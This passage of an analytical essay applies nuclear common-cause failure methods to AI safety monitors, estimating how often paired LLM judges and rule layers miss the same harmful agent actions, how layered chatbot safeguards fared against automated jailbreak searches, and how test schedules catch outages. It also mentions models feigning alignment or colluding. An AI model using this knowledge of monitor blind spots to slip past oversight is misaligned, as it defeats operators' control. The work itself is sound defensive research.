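and the other half of the cycle gives the same result with the checks swapped. NEI lists this formula beside λ²T²/3 for tests done at about the same time. Staggering reduces the time when both checks are down by 37.5%, so the 40-day interval in the running example becomes 51 days.

Staggered tests help more with shared failures, because one check or the other is tested every T/2 and either test can reveal that both are down. The average wait to discover a shared failure falls from T/2 to T/4, which halves the shared-cause part of the risk. In NEI's alpha-factor formulas, that part is α₂Q with staggered tests and 2α₂Q/(α₁ + 2α₂) otherwise, where Q is a single check's unavailability, λT/2. With the 19-event record above, these come to 5.3% and 10% of Q.

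Staggering lengthens the interval from about 13 days to 24 at β = 0.1, and from 3.6 days to just over seven at β = 0.4. The interval is the time between two tests of the same check, so the operator meets the same limit with a little over half as many tests. Testing B the day after A would lose nearly all of this benefit.

The calculation depends on what the operator does after a failed test. *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) describes a procedure in which, if one component fails its test, staff immediately test all the others in the group and repair any that have failed. If the operator instead repairs A and waits for B's scheduled test, B may already be down, leaving the agent with a single working check for another half-interval. If the repair did not remove the cause, A may soon fail again while B is still down.

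Krcal and Bäckström's software treats a passed test of component A as ruling out a shared-cause failure of A and B, so the test also lowers the calculated probability that B has failed. With five sets of published alpha factors for four components, this reduced each component's calculated failure probability by 3% to 22%. An analyst could instead assume that B fails just as often as before and move the excluded probability to other kinds of failure. Krcal and Bäckström consider this more cautious, but leave open when each approach is reasonable. They also warn against counting the benefit twice by using the staggered formula in a simulation that already models the test dates.

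NEI recommends that a plant keep a staggered schedule unless it has a sufficient basis for the alpha factors used to justify dropping it. A similar caution applies to AI monitors. If a provider replaces the model behind two judges and both become worse at spotting leaked passwords, we learn little about one judge when the other passes a test on deleted databases.

### The Salem breakers

In 1983 a shared cause disabled both automatic shutdown breakers at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The two circuit breakers were wired in series, so either one could cut the power that held up the reactor's control rods, letting them drop into the core and stop the reaction.

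On February 22, low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, operators who had seen the water level falling shut the reactor down by hand. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that investigators focused on why operators had shut the reactor down manually and missed the breaker failure. The plant restarted, and on February 25 both breakers failed again, with 25 seconds passing before the operators acted. The company re-examined the February 22 computer printout and found the earlier failure only after the regulator asked questions.

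Neither event damaged the reactor. The NRC later estimated a combined probability of about 0.46% that events like these would lead to core damage. People also don't always notice when safety equipment fails during a real demand. At Salem, a successful manual shutdown hid the failure for days. A human who happens to stop a harmful command could hide an AI monitor's failure in the same way.

#### What the breakers shared and what testing missed

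Each breaker had an "undervoltage" attachment, a latch that should have released when the shutdown signal cut its electrical supply, but both latches stuck. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that NRC staff found several possible contributors, including dirt, nicked surfaces and more frequent operation than the design intended. The staff judged the main cause to be excessive wear, made worse by a lack of lubrication and improper maintenance. The plant had run no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since installing them.

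A breaker at Salem's Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982, and another had failed during a real shutdown on January 6, 1983. Staff then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1's breakers. A representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised the work, but staff did not follow Westinghouse's latest written recommendations. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. According to NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, the regulator had also told plants about closely related breaker problems in notices from 1977, 1979 and 1981. "ATWS" stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.

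Salem already staggered its tests. Staff tested one breaker each month, so each was tested every two months. They also operated the breakers every week, but with a different device, the "shunt trip", so this did not test whether the undervoltage latch would release. On February 20, two days before the first double failure, both breakers opened correctly during real shutdowns. A latch that sticks only some of the time can pass a test and fail soon afterwards, which the formulas above do not allow for. Because of the number of failures, NRC staff called the testing programme "ineffective".

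#### Two intervals for one target

In March 1983, before the plant restarted, NRC staff calculated how often it should test the breakers. *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) gives two versions of the calculation, both for a target unavailability of 0.003%.

Houston first treated the pair as a single system that fails as a whole. Westinghouse reactors in the United States had had one such failure, at Salem, in about 250 reactor-years, or 0.004 a year. At that rate, the formula λT/2 gives an interval of about six days. Houston next treated the breakers as fully independent. Individual breakers had failed 21 times in 220 reactor-years, or 0.095 times a year, and λ²T²/3 gives an interval of about 35 days.

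A small proportion of shared failures is enough to shorten the interval. A shared rate of 0.004 within a total of 0.095 corresponds to a β of about 4%. With these rates, the beta-factor formula gives an interval of 5.4 days, almost the same as if the breakers always failed together. The independent failures hardly affect the interval because the target is so strict.

Houston called the results preliminary and said both models might be "grossly oversimplified". The six-day figure is based on a single event, and counting the two February failures separately would halve it. The calculation that assumed independent failures was no more reliable, since using Westinghouse's breaker data would have lengthened its interval from 35 days to two and a half years.

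Houston suggested testing both the undervoltage latch and the shunt trip every 30 days, rather than every six. The company had proposed testing the latch monthly and the shunt trip weekly. Houston supported the monthly tests but thought the weekly ones might do more harm than good, because staff could forget to return the equipment to its normal state. Each test also created a shared cause of failure, since the remaining breaker and the temporary replacement for the one under test both depended on the same signal electronics.

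The final schedule set some tests by event and others by calendar. Dircks lists tests of the latch, the shunt trip and the manual shutdown switches before every reactor startup, unless staff had done them within the previous 24 hours. Every month staff would test both devices and measure the breakers' speed. Every six months they would lubricate the breakers and measure the force the latch could deliver and the force needed to open the breaker. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, these measurements could reveal wear before it caused a failure.

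#### What regulators asked about test intervals

In July 1983 the NRC asked the owners of all US reactors to analyse unplanned shutdowns before restarting, maintain their breakers and test their shutdown systems while the plant was running (*Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*). At reactors with this type of breaker, the automatic signal also had to operate the shunt trip, which had previously worked only by manual command.

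The shunt trip had opened the breakers both times the undervoltage latches failed at Salem. Houston explains that it was less vulnerable because its mechanism was simpler, it used a separate power supply, and its coil was not permanently energised and so not constantly hot. More than 70% of known failures of such breakers came from the undervoltage mechanism, so a second way of opening them addressed most of the failures. According to NRC minutes, one reviewer, W. Kerr, still asked how a different shutdown system would address a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. His objection has some force, because the same staff would maintain the new equipment, and a jammed breaker could fail to open with either device.

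The NRC also asked owners whether their test intervals were short enough. Its *Safety Evaluation Report* lists what they had to consider: uncertainty about the failure rates of individual components and about common-cause failures, the loss of redundancy during tests, mistakes by testers, and wear caused by testing. The owners' studies found that common causes and human error contributed most to the unavailability of the shutdown systems.

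The NRC concluded that monthly tests were adequate. It judged that testing more than once a week would generally be impractical, and that even weekly tests would at best cut the chance of failure by a factor of less than four. That is close to the reduction expected when shared failures dominate and risk falls in proportion to the test interval T. If independent failures had dominated, weekly tests would have cut the risk by a factor of about 19. The NRC added that more frequent tests could increase shared failures by putting extra stress on the equipment, and that tests could not detect every potential failure.

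Software does not wear out, but tests of AI monitors are also limited in what they can detect. If the tests always come through a special testing account, a monitor could pass every one while switched off for real traffic.

### How often whole groups fail

Common-cause failures are too rare for most countries to study from their own records, so nine countries, whose 202 reactors make up about 48% of the world's total, pool their reports through the ICDE. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events. In 173 of them, every component in the group failed completely, and in another 267, at least two did, but not all. The rest were milder. In some, for example, the components still worked but had begun to deteriorate.

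The table covers several kinds of equipment. A group-year is one year of experience with one group of similar components that do the same job. The last column is the number of group-years divided by the number of complete failures.

| Equipment | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
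| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 11,620 | 1,162 |
| Circuit breakers | 121 | 7 | 26,467 | 3,781 |
| Digital control systems | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |
| All equipment | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,211 |

The rates in the table differ widely between kinds of equipment. A group of diesel generators fails completely nearly 19 times as often as a group of circuit breakers. These figures do not give β directly, because that also requires the number of failures that affected only one component, which the ICDE database records separately.

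Digital control systems are the closest of these to AI monitors, since one software fault can be present in every copy. Half of the ten recorded events disabled the whole group, compared with 8% for all equipment. But ten events in 59 group-years are too few to support a reliable rate. The project only recently began collecting these events, and Chatri and colleagues say its members intend to focus on qualitative lessons from them. The figures are a reason to suspect that copies of the same software will often fail together, but they do not give a value of β for a pair of AI monitors.

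The causes of these failures may apply to AI monitors better than the rates do. Complete failures came mainly from human actions in design or operation, and less from manufacturing defects. In a separate review of 142 events linked to weak safety culture, mistakes by plant staff and inadequate procedures accounted for about 77%. Staff use one procedure for every component in a group, and the same people often carry it out, so one mistake can affect the whole group. Chatri and colleagues suggest having different people test and maintain the redundant components. An AI operator could likewise have different engineers update each monitor, on different days.

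### Borrowed values of β

Because shared failures are rare, engineers often take β or the alpha factors from other plants, or from similar equipment from other manufacturers. But β depends on local conditions. The same model of pump may have a higher β at a plant where one technician services every unit than at one where separate teams maintain each unit. Chatri and colleagues acknowledge that plants differ in design, maintenance and monitoring, and that one country may require reports of minor faults when another does not. In trial calculations for diesel generators and pumps, they found significant differences within some of the pooled data.

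They address this by removing plants and events that do not match the equipment under study and including the remaining differences in the uncertainty. Their resulting estimates were close to those in other published sources. Other engineers adjust β to the equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, provide separate values and checklists for different equipment, based on operating experience in the petroleum industry. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examine a method that includes the causes of failures in the estimate.

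Borrowed estimates can be too high or too low. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory warn that uncertainty about common-cause failures may lead analysts to overestimate them, which could distort risk-based decisions. Deciding which components belong in the same group is one difficulty. AI operators face the same choice when two monitors use different models but the same cloud provider, logging system and on-call team.

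These replies work for pumps and generators because engineers have decades of records to match and adjust. Applying a value from pumps to AI monitors would extend the method much further, and estimating β directly raises the separate problem of how many events an operator would need. An operator can still calculate the interval for a range of β values. In the running example, the 0.1% limit requires tests every 13 days if β is 0.1, every 3.6 days if it is 0.4, and every day and a half if the two checks always fail together. If an automated test costs a few cents and can detect the shared failures, the operator can run it daily and meet the limit whatever β is. The exact value matters more when each test takes a person's time, or when the limit is so strict that even daily tests are too far apart.

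## How often AI monitors miss the same cases

The beta factor describes checks that stop working at the same time. Two monitors can also work without a fault and still miss the same harmful actions. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that every monitor in a set misses. For two monitors, it depends on how often each one misses and on their *error correlation*, φ, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases.

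### Calculating the joint miss rate

If two monitors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, their joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term, p₁p₂, is what the joint miss rate would be if the two monitors were independent, and the second term adds the effect of correlation between their misses. Suppose each monitor scores 1 on a harmful case it misses and 0 on one it catches. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both monitors miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. This average equals the product of the two average scores, p₁p₂, plus their covariance, which is φ times the product of their standard deviations. The second term contains a square root because a score that is 1 for a fraction p of cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

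Two of the language-model judges in Yang's experiments each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of harmful actions. The correlation adds about 4.1 percentage points (0.43 × 10.5% × 89.5%), so both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the rate expected from independent misses. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it 49% of the time.

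The same correlation multiplies the joint miss rate by more when each monitor misses fewer cases. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of cases would both miss 0.01% of them. If φ were 0.1, they would both miss 0.11%, about eleven times as many.

φ can also look low when the overlap is almost complete, because it can reach 1 only if both monitors have the same miss rate. A judge built on GPT-5.5 let through 8 of Yang's harmful actions, and one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 let through 59. Six of the 8 were also among the 59, yet φ was only 0.25. With miss rates so far apart, it could not have exceeded 0.35 even if the judges had shared all eight. An operator is therefore safer counting joint misses directly than comparing correlations.

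### Rules and judges on the same harmful actions

Yang gave one rule layer and four judges the same 1,119 agent actions, each already labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The miss rates come from the 560 actions labelled "block". Three of the judges used Claude models and the fourth used GPT-5.5. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges, because many descriptions named the threat. The rule layer could still read the descriptions, but removing them changed only two of its 560 verdicts.

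To compare sets of layers with different miss rates, Yang calculates each set's *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each had the set's typical miss rate. The formula is ln P / ln g, where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. If one layer lets through 10.5% of harmful actions, two independent layers with the same miss rate let through 1.1%. The two judges that let through 5.2% are therefore worth about 1.3 layers.

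The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions got past every layer in a set. It counts "review" verdicts, which escalate an action to a human, first as catches and then as misses.

| Layers | Missed by all (escalation = catch) | Equivalent layers | Missed by all (escalation = miss) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 29 (5.2%) | 1.32 | 35 (6.3%) | 1.32 |
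| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 6 (1.1%) | 1.40 | 27 (4.8%) | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 (0.9%) | 1.79 | 19 (3.4%) | 1.65 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 (1.3%) | 2.06 | 7 (1.3%) | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 (0.4%) | 1.80 | 10 (1.8%) | 1.88 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 (0.4%) | 2.25 | 2 (0.4%) | 2.77 |

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Across all the pairs and both ways of counting, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rule layer with one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. If escalations count as misses, the rule layer combined with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions (7 to 14) than all four judges together (19).

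Complete overlap gives a value of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, complete overlap would give 1.31 when escalations count as catches, so the measured 1.40 is close to the worst possible result.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions. Each pair of the DeepSeek judge and one of the other four was worth between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, about the same as two Claude judges.

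A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to what it added to the judges. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But the pack caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught nearly all the same actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions alone, but it caught two or three that each set of three judges had missed.

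### Counting escalations

GPT-5.5 made the 47 escalations described earlier. No other layer escalated more than 17 harmful actions, so how escalations are counted affects GPT-5.5's apparent value most. If they count as catches, all three Claude judges miss the same 26 actions, and GPT-5.5 catches 21 of those, eight of them by escalating. If they count as misses, all three Claude judges miss the same 32 actions, and GPT-5.5 stops 13. Yang found that the choice of counting method reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most.

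The right way to count escalated actions depends on how many the reviewers stop, and Yang had no data on that. An operator with such data can calculate a figure in between. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both let through the same 6 harmful actions, and at least one of them escalated another 21 that neither blocked. Testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of those 21 actions, about 4.3% of all harmful actions would still go through. Reviewers who see only a few flagged actions a day might do much better than those testers, who were approving a long series of routine commands.

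### Why independence is still unproven

The rule layer's misses showed no detectable correlation with any judge's. This does not show that the misses are independent, which Yang tried to establish with a separate test. The test divides the odds that a judge misses an action when the rule layer also misses it by the odds when the rule layer catches it. A ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated, and Yang required the ratio to be between one half and two.

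None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed. Three of them could not have passed with only 560 actions, even if the true ratio had been 1. The plausible range of the ratio for the rule layer and GPT-5.5 was 0.31 to 10, which includes both independence and a strong tendency to fail together.

A looser test required φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly related. Yang had planned this comparison as a check on the test and rejected the test because the two judges passed. Much smaller correlations would matter in practice. If φ between the rule layer and the Opus judge were 0.05, they would both miss about 1.9% of cases instead of 1.4%.

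The choice of cases may also favour the rule layer. Its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and had added rules after finding gaps with another. Yang therefore ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of command-line code that another team had assembled. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, the overlap in their misses was about midway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges overlapped more, but multiplying the miss rates of the rule layer and a judge would still have underestimated how often both missed the same case. None of these experiments included an attacker trying to get past both layers.

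### Hard cases and shared misses

Monitors can miss the same cases without sharing a flaw. Suppose that a fifth of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and that each of two monitors misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each monitor then has a miss rate of 10%. If their misses are independent among the hard actions, a quarter of those actions get past both monitors. That is 5% of all harmful actions, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%.

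These invented figures are close to those measured for the Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges, so differences in difficulty could in principle explain all of the judges' overlap. Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap difficulty actually explains, scoring each action by how many other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for the score and how escalations were counted. The rest may come from something the judges share, such as similar training, or from difficulty that the score didn't capture.

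The cause affects what an operator should expect elsewhere, though it does not change how many of Yang's harmful actions got through. The two monitors in the example would jointly miss 1.25% of an agent's harmful actions if one in twenty were hard, and 12.5% if half were hard. A joint miss rate measured on one set of cases therefore applies to another only if the mix of easy and hard cases is similar.

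### Panels of judges on other tasks

Several studies have measured shared errors among language models on tasks other than stopping harmful actions. They usually express the result as an effective number of independent judges,

N/(1 + (N−1)φ̄),

where N is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. As N grows, this number approaches 1/φ̄, so adding judges eventually stops helping.

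*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

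The effective number describes how much a panel gains from averaging votes. For monitors that can each stop an action, the relevant measure is how often all of them are wrong at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By that measure, Yang's formula makes the panel worth about 2.6 layers, which supports much the same conclusion as the effective number.

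In the main experiment of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The panel used five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, to pick the better of two responses. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about the safety of responses, their accuracy fell to 71% and their correlation was 0.60.

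Stronger and weaker models shared few errors. On the general dataset, the average correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open model was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok (93.3%). In a majority vote, weaker judges can outvote a correct one. This can't happen when any single monitor can block an action, although each added monitor can raise more false alarms.

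An average correlation can also hide a serious weakness. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that the majority was wrong mainly where a biased subgroup of judges agreed. The majority's decisions became less accurate, but the measured correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so an operator looking only at the average would have thought the panel had improved.

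*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering more than 350 models. It analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

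These percentages measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so they cannot serve as φ in the joint miss formula. They also don't carry over to monitors that only allow or block, because such a monitor has just one way to miss. The study supports choosing monitors with different developers and architectures, but it also gives a reason to expect the best models to make overlapping errors regardless of developer or architecture.

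Using a different kind of model may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds of judge graded essays, conversations and other work against written criteria. On the grades that each decision model got wrong with the most confidence, the language-model judges gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time for one decision model and 87% for the other. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. At least one of the decision models is itself an adapted language model, so the two kinds of judge probably have more in common than a language model has with a list of text patterns.

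Choosing the safer of two responses is the closest of these tasks to monitoring, but a monitor usually sees only one proposed action. Inference puzzles, exam questions and essay grading resemble monitoring less, and harmful actions may be rarer and more deliberately disguised than anything in those datasets. The results still support Yang's finding that language models share many errors and that changing provider removes few of them. Yang's figures are the better starting point for estimating a joint miss rate because they come from judges deciding whether to stop agent actions.

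### Testing layers separately and together

In Yang's experiments, every layer received the same action and none changed it, so combining their recorded verdicts gives a reasonable estimate of how the whole set performs. This method fails when one safeguard changes what the next one receives, or when an attacker adapts to the whole set.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards intended to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests, using automated attacks that searched for prompts able to get past them. They separate three quantities that people tend to treat as one "correlation":

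- How far two safeguards are vulnerable to the same harmful requests, when the attacker can write a different prompt for each safeguard.
- How often two safeguards fail on the same prompt. This is the correlation in the joint miss formula, which requires both monitors to judge the same case.
- How often attacks succeed against the complete set. Strictly this is a success rate, and it is what someone running the chatbot needs to know.

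#### The same requests

The correlations across requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the strongest safeguard, a separate "guard" model that classifies prompts and responses. Safeguards can show correlations of this size without sharing any weakness, because the chatbot answered some requests more readily than others. When the researchers ran the same attack twice against the chatbot with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how readily the chatbot answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation, but only 34% on a second chatbot that refused more often.

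#### The same prompt

Two safeguards tested on the same 800 attack prompts had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of them, so the outcome depended entirely on the chatbot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the prompts with no safeguard, which shows whether a high correlation comes from shared errors or from safeguards that do nothing. The equivalent for AI monitors would be to check how many test cases each one blocks before calculating φ.

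#### The complete set

Attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected chatbot, and between 65% and 75% of the time with one of the six weaker safeguards in place. The share of requests that got past all six in separate tests predicted a success rate of 47% against the complete set, but the measured rate was 57%.

Multiplying the six separate success rates predicts about 14%. That is far too low, partly because each rate already includes the attacks that the chatbot resisted without help, so multiplying counts this resistance six times. Adding up the layers also overestimated the protection from the four pairs that the researchers attacked directly. None of these pairs did better than the stronger of its two safeguards.

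Separate tests underestimated false alarms as well. The seven safeguards caused refusals on 60 of 100 harmless prompts when tested one at a time, and on 83 when used together, including 23 that no safeguard had caused to be refused alone. One safeguard added instructions to the chatbot and another altered the prompt, so the safeguards behaved differently together than they did separately.

When the guard model was included, about 2% of attacks succeeded, too few to compare with the prediction. The guard model let through 3% of attempts from one automated attacker and 19% from another, which had tried far fewer prompts. The chatbots were small open models and the tests used 100 harmful requests, so these percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The interactions could occur in any set of checks where one check edits or summarises what another reviews, and only a test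 of the complete set would reveal them.

### Shared weaknesses in training

Failures can start to overlap before anyone chooses a monitor. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. For each technique, they ask whether any of seven conditions could make it fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, or several AI systems colluding. Their answers rest on argument and existing research, not on measured failure rates.

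Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training methods, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it. Language-model monitors face a similar problem when recognising a harmful action takes as much skill as devising it.

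Six of the seven techniques could also fail if a model behaved well in training but badly in new situations. The exception is a proposed AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be less capable for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it. They suggest combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because the two share few weaknesses. No one yet knows whether debate works in practice.

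Their comparison cannot provide a value for φ, but it suggests that an operator should ask how two monitors were trained as well as which company sells them.

### Combining misses with outages

Suppose an operator runs the two judges that each miss 10.5% of harmful actions. Each judge also has 0.5 hidden outages a year, as in the running example, and the operator tests both on the same day every month. The outages are independent of each other and of the judges' misses.

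Both judges are working 95.9% of the time, and 5.2% of harmful actions then get through. One judge is down 4.1% of the time, leaving the other to miss 10.5%. Both are down 0.06% of the time, when everything gets through. The overall share is

0.959 × 5.2% + 0.041 × 10.5% + 0.0006 × 100% ≈ 5.5%.

If the judges' misses were independent, the 5.2% would fall to 1.1% and the total would be about 1.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other test intervals and for a rule layer combined with one judge. The yearly figures use the exact failure curve because the straight-line approximation is too inaccurate over a year.

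| Test interval | Two judges, measured overlap | Two judges, if misses were independent | Rules and one judge, measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.4% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 1 month | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests more than halves the share of harmful actions that get past the two judges. Moving from monthly to daily tests reduces it only from 5.5% to 5.2%, because with monthly tests, nearly all the harmful actions that get through do so while both judges are working. Even if the outages had a beta factor of 0.1, the share with monthly tests would rise only to about 5.6%.

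The figure cannot fall below the joint miss rate of about 5.2%, however often the operator repeats the same test. Replacing one judge with the rule layer and keeping the monthly tests would reduce the figure to 1.7%, a far larger reduction than the operator would get from testing the two judges thirty times as often. The operator would first need to check that the rules cover the agent's kind of work, since Yang's rule layer missed more than half of the harmful actions in an area its rules did not cover.

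## Failures caused by updates, new conditions and attackers

The formula λT/2 assumes a constant failure rate, which describes software poorly. A program will usually keep working as before if nothing in it or around it changes. It is more likely to break when someone replaces the model, edits the instructions, moves traffic to other servers or gives the agent a new kind of work. A few faults, such as a full disk or an expired password, develop with time alone, but most of the risk falls on particular days, which the operator often knows in advance.

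### Testing after each change

Suppose an operator can run three tests in 90 days. It could run them on a calendar schedule, on days 30, 60 and 90, or right after each of its three updates to the monitor, on days 12, 33 and 41. If the update on day 33 breaks the monitor, the calendar schedule leaves it broken for 27 days, until the test on day 60. Testing after each update reveals the failure the same day, with the same number of tests.

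Suppose instead that the updates all go well, but on day 45 the company that supplies the monitor's model replaces the model without notice, and the monitor stops working. A test on the calendar schedule detects the failure 15 days later. An operator who tests only after updates won't detect it until the next update, some time after day 90, and the monitor stays broken until then.

The table compares average results over many years. It uses the running example's 0.5 failures a year and assumes 12 updates a year, at random times, with a test within an hour of each. It also assumes, using invented proportions, that updates cause three-quarters of the failures and unannounced changes cause the rest.

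| Schedule | Tests per year | Time the monitor is down |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 12 | 2.1% |
| After each update | 12 | 1.0% |
| Twice a month | 24 | 1.0% |
| After each update and once a month | 24 | 0.4% |

Running 12 of the calendar tests right after updates instead helps as much as doubling the number of calendar tests. This mixed schedule does best because it finds failures caused by updates almost immediately, while other failures go undetected for about 11 days on average, until the next test of either kind. With 24 evenly spaced tests, all failures go undetected for about 7.6 days on average. The mixed schedule therefore finds failures sooner on average as long as unannounced changes cause less than about two-thirds of them.

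The monthly tests also cover quiet periods. A team that freezes all updates for three months would otherwise run no tests in that time.

An operator can do better still by testing a new version before it takes over real traffic. That test can miss a mistake in the live settings, so it is worth testing again after the switch. If an update changes something that several monitors share, such as a settings file, the operator needs to test all of them, because the update could make them fail together.

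### Changes nobody announced

An operator can detect some unannounced changes by recording which model answers each request. When an older version of Claude Opus replaced the one Yang requested, the recorded model name was usually the only sign of the change, though 12 of the 50 substitutions followed a recorded refusal.

The substitutions were also uneven across the collections. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the collection about cloud accounts and software supply chains, but only 32% of those in the collection the developers had used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. A tester who used only the tuning collection would have tested the older model much less often than one who used the cloud and supply-chain collection.

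Many operators request a model by a general name, which the provider can assign to any version. Yang asked for "deepseek-chat", and a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 requests. Asking for an exact version is safer, and software can start a test automatically whenever the provider returns a different model name.

A monitor's behaviour can change even when its model version stays the same. In two of Yang's collections, both recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge raised 6 and 76 false alarms on the same 379 harmless actions, and missed 38 and 21 of the same 560 harmful ones. The conditions differed, including how the judge received the cases. The drop from 76 false alarms to 4 after the switch to Claude Sonnet 5 may therefore be due more to those conditions than to the new model. A change to a judge's instructions, or to how software groups its requests, is as much a reason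 to test as a new model is.

Some changes do not affect the miss rate. Yang's DeepSeek judge missed about 8% of harmful actions in both an older and a newer collection, while its false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. An operator cannot tell whether a change is harmful without testing.

#### How long developers took to notice

Providers can be slow to notice faults in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the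 company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one fault that sent short requests to servers configured for very long ones. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who sent one case in that hour would have had an 84% chance of missing the faulty route, and would have needed 18 cases for a 95% chance of sending at least one through it. On Google's Vertex AI platform, the same fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so tests there would have revealed almost nothing about the model on Anthropic's own service.

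These faults affected a general-purpose model rather than a safeguard, but a company using the model as a judge could have received worse verdicts in the same weeks. It would probably have had fewer complaints from which to notice the problem.

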